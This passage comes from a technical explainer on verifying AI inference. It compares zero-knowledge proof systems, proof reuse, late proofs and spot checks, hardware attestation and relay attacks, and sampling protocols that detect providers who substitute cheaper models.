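| FlashProve-Next, 153 spot checks | Qwen3-0.6B | – | RTX 6000D | 450.2 s | 8 MiB | 10 ms |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB per request | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |

The proofs establish different things, so the rows are not a ranking. Sable covers the whole reply, FlashProve covers a single token by default, and FlashProve-Next covers a random sample of the calculation. The 183 kB figure for zkLLM comes from its original paper, not the 2026 run.

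Proving has become much faster. zkGPT proves about 0.4 tokens per second, Sable about 44 and FlashProve about 110. Sable and FlashProve also handle far larger models than zkGPT. The start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB.

Proof size depends more on the type of commitment than on the size of the model. Xia and colleagues proved the same block of a language model with different commitments. Commitments based on elliptic curves gave a proof under 1 MB that took about 6 seconds to check, while one based on hashes gave a 6.6 MB proof that took 2.4 seconds. The two versions also used different number systems, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference.

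### Two results for zkLLM

In March, Anchuri and colleagues reported 388.3 seconds for zkLLM with a 7-billion-weight model. In November, Xia and colleagues reported 33.6 seconds for just one of the 32 layers in a model of the same size. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 18 minutes, nearly three times as long as the March result. For a text of 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues reported 47.8 seconds per layer, which would be about 25.5 minutes for all 32.

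The conditions differ in several other ways. Xia and colleagues used a reworked version of the public code with made-up weights, and ran the protocol interactively instead of applying the Fiat-Shamir transform. Their server was shared, but this probably explains little of the gap, since one layer still took 29.1 seconds on a machine they had to themselves. Anchuri and colleagues don't give the text length for their zkLLM run, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining gap it explains.

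The November timings are also for proofs that do not identify a model. Xia and colleagues found that the reworked code does not tie the values of the weights to the proven claim, so a proof still passes after someone changes the weights. A corrected program might take longer than 33.6 seconds.

### A thousand identical requests

In the zkGPT measurement, the server generated a 64-token reply in 94.55 milliseconds but took 147.7 seconds to prove it, about 1,560 times as long. A provider can avoid this proving time by reusing a proof.

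Suppose 1,000 clinics send the same test question, and the provider makes its proofs one after another:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Running the model 1,000 times | 95 seconds |
| Making one proof and sending it to every clinic | 147.7 seconds |
| Making a new proof for each clinic | 41 hours |

Adding a nonce takes almost no computing time, but it rules out the second option, so the provider needs 41 hours instead of two and a half minutes. With Zairn's location proofs, the same change would add a little over a minute.

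Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT stops getting faster beyond 16 threads because it spends its time waiting for memory. A single proof for 64 tokens uses up to 240.5 GB of memory, and one for 256 tokens uses 532.4 GB.

zkComposer splits the calculation into parts and proves them in parallel. The prover first commits to the values that pass from each part to the next. Neighbouring proofs use the same commitment, which ensures that each part starts from exactly the values the previous part produced. This method made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster. At that best speedup, all 1,000 proofs would take about six hours.

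Newer systems have a smaller overhead. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its integer model, or about 90 times as long as running a standard fast version of the same model. FlashProve's overhead is similar. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. A thousand new proofs would then cost $64 and take one graphics processor about 26 hours, while one proof reused a thousand times would still cost 6.4 cents. Faster proving lowers both costs but doesn't change the ratio between them.

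Sharing one proof among several requests lowers the price further. Sable can prove four texts together for 4.4 cents each. But if the texts come from different customers, each customer needs a way to check its own request without seeing the others. Song explicitly requires this of FlashProve-Next.

Providers can also reduce the computing load by reusing stored proofs, making proofs later, or proving only a sample. Each can weaken the binding between a proof and its request unless the provider records the right information when it replies.

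### Caching

Reusing stored proofs, as the IETF inference-chain draft suggests, works only if the statement has no nonce from the client and the reply involves no random draws, or if every request uses the same seed.

To use a stored proof honestly, the provider has to keep its full public input and the date of the original run. When it sends the proof to a second clinic, it should say that the answer is from an earlier run and give the date. It could also sign the second clinic's nonce together with a hash of the stored proof. The signature would show that the provider chose this proof for this request, but not that it ran the model again. Nobody could attach the signature to a different request.

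The provider also has to discard its stored proofs when it updates the model.

### Late proofs

A provider can also answer immediately and generate the proof later, either in the background or only if somebody asks. Xia and colleagues call the second approach "commit first, prove later".

When it replies, the provider has to commit to everything that could otherwise change before it makes the proof:

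- the model commitment;
- the full input, including any hidden prompt and the sampling settings;
- the nonces and the random seed;
- the answer;
- the intermediate values of the calculation.

The clinic needs to receive this commitment with the answer and keep it. Otherwise, the provider would have the only copy and could replace it before anyone asked for a proof.

The last item fills the gap in South and colleagues' challenge system, where a later proof does not show which model produced the original answer. A provider that ran a cheaper model would not have the certified model's intermediate values to commit to. If it committed to other values, it could not make a matching proof later.

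Such a commitment can take very little time to compute. Anchuri and colleagues committed to the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds. Their method checks samples instead of proving the whole calculation.

Storing the values is harder. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-weight model, or about 87 to 148 MB per example. With an exact integer model like Sable's, the provider doesn't need to store the values, because rerunning the model reproduces them. Ordinary floating-point models may give slightly different values when rerun, so FlashProve-Next saves the values while the model runs and leaves the proving to a background program.

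A proof cannot undo a decision made before it arrives. If the clinic sends a patient home while still waiting for the proof, it has acted on an unproven answer.

### Spot checks

A provider can save more time by proving only a random sample of its replies. At zkGPT's speed, the 72 random checks in Kang and colleagues' calculation would take about three hours, compared with 41 hours for all 1,000 proofs.

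This works only if the provider makes the same record for every reply as it would for a late proof, before it learns which replies the verifier will check. If it knew the selection in advance, it could run the promised model for only those requests. An unchecked reply has a record but no proof, so the clinic that received it knows only that the provider would have risked detection by cheating.

FlashProve-Next applies spot checks within a single reply. The number of checks depends on how much cheating the verifier is willing to miss. The version that anyone can verify needs 315 checks to detect a provider that gets at least half of the work wrong. Detecting one that gets at least a tenth wrong takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

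The saving is not yet visible in practice. FlashProve-Next took 450.2 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, while Sable proved every step of a model about fifty times larger in 92.5 seconds. FlashProve-Next is slower partly because it hides the weights and handles the rounding errors of an ordinary floating-point model.

### Storing and checking large proofs

An auditor who wants to recheck an old answer needs the complete proof. A thousand Sable proofs take up about 141 GB, and a thousand FlashProve proofs take up about 19 GB. Verifying the Sable proofs, at 18.8 seconds each, would take one processor core more than five hours.

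Detecting a repeated proof takes far less space than storing the proofs. A clinic can store a 32-byte digest of each statement it has accepted, including the nonce, so a list of 1,000 entries takes 32 kB. It can look up the digest before the slow verification and reject an exact replay almost immediately. The digest should cover the statement, not the proof file, because a prover that still has the witness can usually make a different file for the same statement. The list shows only that the clinic has seen a statement before, so it cannot replace the stored proofs in an audit.

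Large proofs are especially hard to use in smart contracts, because every computer that validates the blockchain has to download and check them. Portal's contract could verify proofs for $1.76 each, but those proofs were for a circuit with fewer than 10,000 constraints. A 134.8 MiB proof is far too large to verify this way.

One solution is *recursion*, which means making a second, much smaller proof that the verifier accepted the first. The circuit for the second proof has to repeat the verifier's work, so Solberg cut the verifier's hash operations from 17.8 million to 4.2 million. At the measured 2.8 microseconds per operation, proving the main equations for these hashes would take about 12 seconds. The rest of the recursive system has not been built yet.

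The small proof would also need the model commitment, the request and the nonce in its own public input. If it proved only that some valid Sable proof exists, anyone could present it for any model or request.

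## What must the verifier still trust?

Suppose the clinic has the registered model commitment, has sent a new nonce with its scan, and has checked a proof whose statement contains both. It then knows that the equations hold for these values. It still has to trust someone that the equations describe the advertised model and that the keys are sound. It also may not know who did the computing.

### The circuit

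A mistake in the circuit can let someone prove a false claim, and context binding will still tie that claim to the right request. Ootani found such a mistake in the prototype of the location app, which must show that a person's squared distance d² is at most r². If the radius is 50 metres and the person is 52 metres away, r² − d² is 2,500 − 2,704 = −204. Modulo the circuit's prime p, this becomes p − 204, a very large positive number, so the circuit needs extra equations to rule out such values.

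The prototype's program worked out whether the person was in range and gave the answer to the circuit, but no equation forced that answer to be correct. A dishonest prover could enter "yes" at any distance. In tests at two sites with a 50-metre radius, the prototype accepted every distance from 48 to 52 metres, while the corrected circuit rejected everything beyond 50.

Checking a proof doesn't reveal that the circuit is missing an equation, so the clinic has to rely on people who have examined the circuit or on machine-checked mathematics. Song provides 696 machine-checked declarations about FlashProve-Next, but the design deliberately leaves some kinds of cheating outside its guarantee. One kind, "prefix collapse", blanks out most of the model's processing of the prompt. Song estimates that it could save about 70 percent of that work while leaving too few detectable errors for the spot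 checks to catch. The design doesn't guard against prefix collapse because Song considers it too exotic to be realistic. Nobody has measured how it would affect the answers.

### Keys, registries and nonces

Zairn uses Groth16, a proof system that, like KZG commitments, needs a *trusted setup* with secret random values. A user of the app therefore has to trust that whoever ran the setup deleted those values. Sable needs no trusted setup, but its security still depends on its hash functions.

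Unless the weights are open, the clinic also has to trust the registry that published the model commitment, or whoever inspected the model on its behalf.

Solberg adds that the client must convert its own text into tokens. A proof about a language model concerns a list of token numbers, so a client that lets the server do the conversion might accept a proof about a different question.

The provider still has some influence when the client chooses the nonce, because it can refuse to answer. In Sable, the nonce affects the random draws, so a provider that doesn't want to return the resulting answer could report an error and wait for the client to try again with a new nonce. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send a nonce only under a commitment that obliges the provider to answer.

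A prover can have an honest reason to refuse a request. Sable's integer model has no defined result if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so the prover has to stop. The client can confirm that this happened by running the model itself if the weights are open, but would have to trust the provider if they are secret.

### Who can make a fresh proof?

Context binding still leaves an attacker the option of fresh proving, which requires a witness.

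| Witness | Who can make a new proof | What a proof with the verifier's nonce shows about its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates near a public point | Anyone | Nothing |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | They had the computing power, or paid someone who did |
| Secret weights | Anyone who has the weights and any random values in the commitment | They had the weights |

Anyone can get open weights, like the coordinates in the location app, but using them takes work. A rival company, a reseller or the clinic itself can afford this work at a few cents per proof. The proof shows that the answer is what the model outputs, but it is no evidence that a particular provider ran the model.

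Adding the provider's name to the public input does not change this, because anyone making a proof can enter any name. The provider would have to sign the statement with its own key. Even then, as in Hermes' Seal, the signature would show only that the provider vouches for the answer.

If the clinic only wants the model's answer, it need not care who ran the model. But it may care a great deal if the provider promised to keep scans in its own data centre, or if a contract makes the company that ran the model liable for errors.

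If the weights are secret, only a person or company that has them can produce a fresh proof. That could be the developer, a cloud host, a business partner or a thief. But a reseller without the weights can still supply a proof by forwarding the clinic's scan and nonce to the developer and passing back the result, as in the mafia fraud.

A FlashProve-Next proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the computation. A provider could therefore write a reply with a model that needs less computation, then run the advertised model over the finished text to produce the record. Song accepts this as a legitimate way to speed up generation if every token follows the advertised model's sampling rule. Producing the record afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the advertised model honestly.

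Proofs that leak information about the weights would gradually enlarge the group that can make new ones. Solberg calculates how fast this would happen with Sable. Each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen blocks from every encoded column of weights, and half of a column's blocks are enough to reconstruct it. For a column with 2²² blocks, the expected fraction revealed after T proofs is

1 − e^(−153T/2²²),

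which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. At Sable's speed for 4,096-token proofs, a single graphics processor would produce that many in about 20 days. Anyone who had collected them all could then reconstruct the weights and start making proofs.

### Public and interactive proofs

If the clinic stores a public proof with its public input, an auditor can repeat the clinic's check years later. The record of an interactive or designated-verifier proof can't convince the auditor, because the clinic could have helped to fake it.

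In return, a live verifier can make do with fewer checks, because it limits how often the provider can try. FlashProve-Next divides its spot checks into three groups. If half the work in a group is wrong, each check misses the problem with probability 1/2. The public version makes 105 checks per group and assumes up to 2⁶⁴ private attempts, so a cheating provider succeeds with probability of at most about

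2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

When the client or an auditor supplies the seed, the provider makes only 51 checks per group, which is less than half as much checking work. Assuming at most 2³⁰ attempts, the risk rises to about 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁵¹ = 2⁻²¹. Someone also has to supply the seeds honestly and count the attempts.

A public source of random numbers could make some interactive proofs useful to auditors. The provider would first publish its commitment with a reliable timestamp, and a random number that appeared later would determine the questions. An auditor could then confirm that the commitment came before the random number, without relying on the clinic. Portal uses Ethereum's random values in a similar way for its nonces.

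### Hardware attestation

A secure processor can provide evidence of which software ran. It runs a program in an isolated area, often called an *enclave*, and calculates a hash of the program, known as its *measurement*. It then puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The report can also include a short value that the program supplies, such as a hash of a nonce and an answer.

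Attestation needs no circuit, so the provider can run its ordinary model. It also gives some evidence of where the computation took place, which a proof of inference does not. But the clinic has to trust the chip, which Song says includes trusting the manufacturer's root keys, the firmware and the processor's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Attestation also requires particular hardware, and Song notes that the method does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

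A machine's owner may also be able to open and tamper with it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses this with evidence that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises make physical attacks infeasible. The clinic then trusts that organisation's guards and locks as well as the chip.

Reports are also vulnerable to relay attacks. A client often receives a report over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections. If the report contains only the client's nonce, an intermediary can obtain a genuine report from an honest machine and present it on its own connection. According to *TEE Anchor*, stronger designs also include connection-specific data in the report, such as the server's certificate. The intermediary then needs to steal a private key from the secure hardware.

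*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states the general problem that a valid service identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. The signed tokens in the location app failed for the same reason.

### PRA-TLS

Even a genuine enclave depends on the ordinary program that calls it. In a diagnostic service, for example, that program could swap the patient's scan before passing it to the enclave, and the report would look normal. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, designed a protocol that checks the calling program as well. It uses no zero-knowledge proofs, but it addresses replay and relay directly:

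1. The verifier sends a nonce to the enclave while they set up a connection.
2. The enclave forwards the nonce, through the calling program, to a trusted background program called the *attester daemon*.
3. The daemon measures the calling program. It also has a security chip sign a report that covers the nonce and the software the machine started with.
4. A second enclave, controlled by the daemon, encrypts the nonce with a key that only enclaves on the same machine and from the same developer can derive.
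5. The first enclave encrypts the nonce with its own copy of the key. If the results match, it sends all the evidence to the verifier, which compares it with the expected values.

An old report fails because it has the wrong nonce. If a malicious program instead forwards the request to a clean machine, the enclave there derives a different key, so the comparison in step 5 fails.

Sasaki and colleagues checked this reasoning with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Its analysis covers any number of simultaneous sessions and an attacker who can read, block, change and resend messages. Tamarin confirmed that the verifier never accepts the same nonce twice, that it accepts evidence only after both enclaves have derived the same key, and that an attacker cannot alter or forge the evidence.

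These results apply to a simplified model of the protocol in which encryption is unbreakable and TLS is a secure channel. The model also assumes that the firmware, the operating system's core and the daemon stay intact, and that nobody moves the security chip to another computer.

Sasaki and colleagues also left the enclave's attestation out of the model because others had analysed the underlying protocol, RA-TLS. That is a weak point, since the title of the RA-TLS analysis they cite refers to vulnerabilities in the protocol.

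They also built a prototype on Intel's SGX, a widely used type of enclave. Its median connection setup time was 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 for ordinary TLS. This may be acceptable if a clinic keeps one connection open for many requests, but it would be slow if every scan needed a new one.

### Binding a report to a proof

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can complement each other. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) combines them to let agents prove facts about private data. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. The proof is 608 bytes and takes 6.2 milliseconds to generate.

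The proof shows that the *committed* number is within the limit. An agent with an order for $12.5 million could commit to $1 million and prove a true statement about the wrong number. Gopalakrishna therefore has an enclave read the order and binds its report to the proof in both directions:

- The report contains a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the nonce and the order's reference. Nobody can attach it to a different commitment or request.
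- The prover puts a hash of the report into the Fiat-Shamir hash for the proof. Nobody can present the proof with a different report, or with none.

Both parts use the same nonce and expiry time. If they had separate nonces, an attacker might be able to combine a new report with an old proof that had not yet expired.

The verifier also needs to know which program the enclave should be running. The people who set the $10 million limit sign the approved program's measurement with the same key, so an agent cannot substitute its own program.

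Gopalakrishna built and tested the two-way binding, the six-step verification procedure and the registry of approved measurements. These parts work with two standards for connecting AI agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. The implementation lacks the secure hardware, and a mock authority signs the reports with a key that anyone can derive, so for now the reports provide no security. The tests show that the parts work together and that the verifier rejects mismatched evidence.

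The prover and verifier must agree on whether a proof includes a report. In an early version, the prover always included one, but the verifier required it only if somebody had registered a measurement. When nobody had, every honest proof failed.

With real hardware, the verifier would still have to trust the data that enters the enclave. The machine's owner controls its network connection and might supply a false order. Gopalakrishna specifies an encrypted connection from inside the enclave to the official record system, but has not tested it. The registry's maintainers would also have to approve a new measurement every time someone rebuilt the program.

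Gopalakrishna excludes proofs of a model's own reasoning because they take too long, citing about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. That figure comes from a 2024 system. Sable is much faster, but its proofs still take far longer than the 10 to 50 milliseconds that Gopalakrishna allows for an agent's tool call.

Every check adds an entry to a log, and each entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an earlier entry without detection. The log holds only a hash of each proof, so someone also has to keep the proofs if auditors are to check them again.

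### Checking a random path

The sampling protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, published in March 2026, avoids both special hardware and a proof of the whole computation. It works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values.
2. The verifier sends a random number, which selects a path through the network from one output value back to the input, with one value in each layer.
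3. The provider reveals the values on the path, along with the values and weights used to calculate them.
4. The verifier checks these against the two commitments, one to the weights and one to the intermediate values, and repeats each calculation on the path.

Suppose a value on the path depends on two earlier values, 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −1. The verifier calculates 3 · 2 − 1 · 1 = 5, then applies the layer's fixed function, which might replace negative numbers with zero. That function leaves 5 unchanged, so the verifier rejects the answer if the provider committed to 4.

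For Llama-2-7B, the commitment in step 1 takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with more than six minutes for a zkLLM proof on the same computer. The sampling proof is about 3.4 MB, many times larger than zkLLM's, but the verifier checks it in 12.44 milliseconds.

The sampling protocol is fast because the verifier never sees most of the calculation. The verifier relies on the statistical assumption that if two models give clearly different answers, their intermediate values differ in enough places for a random path to reveal the substitution.

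Anchuri and colleagues tested this with the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the base model from which it was made. Although the two have similar weights, their intermediate values differed in every block of layers. The average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge intermediate values for the chat model, but in about 3.5 million path tests, the forged values never came closer than 0.373 to the real ones.

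This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The team measured differences from an honest run of the committed model, but the verifier in the protocol has no such run to compare against. It can only check whether the provider's values are consistent with one another and with the committed weights. The language-model experiment also didn't test a more coarsely rounded copy of the same model, which would be an obvious way for a provider to save money.

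The formal guarantee covers a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's values, but not one that invents values to evade the test. If such a provider changes a single value in a layer of 4,096, one random path has at most a 1/4,096 chance of detecting it. The verifier would need about 12,000 independent paths for a 95 percent chance of detection. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

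The verifier must also trust that somebody computed the commitment to the weights correctly. The provider must accept that every check reveals some of its weights and intermediate values.

The protocol is interactive, and a recording of it is of little use to a later auditor because a provider that knew the path in advance could make only that path consistent. Replacing the verifier's random number with a hash would also be risky, because the provider could privately try different commitments until the hash selected a path that missed the problem. A secure version without interaction is still an open problem.

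Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits with many test questions, and for services that face heavy penalties if a check fails. They also describe a version for two competing servers. If the servers disagree, the verifier repeatedly narrows down the disputed part of the calculation until it can tell which server is wrong. The clinic must then trust that at least one of the two servers is honest, but it doesn't have to know which.
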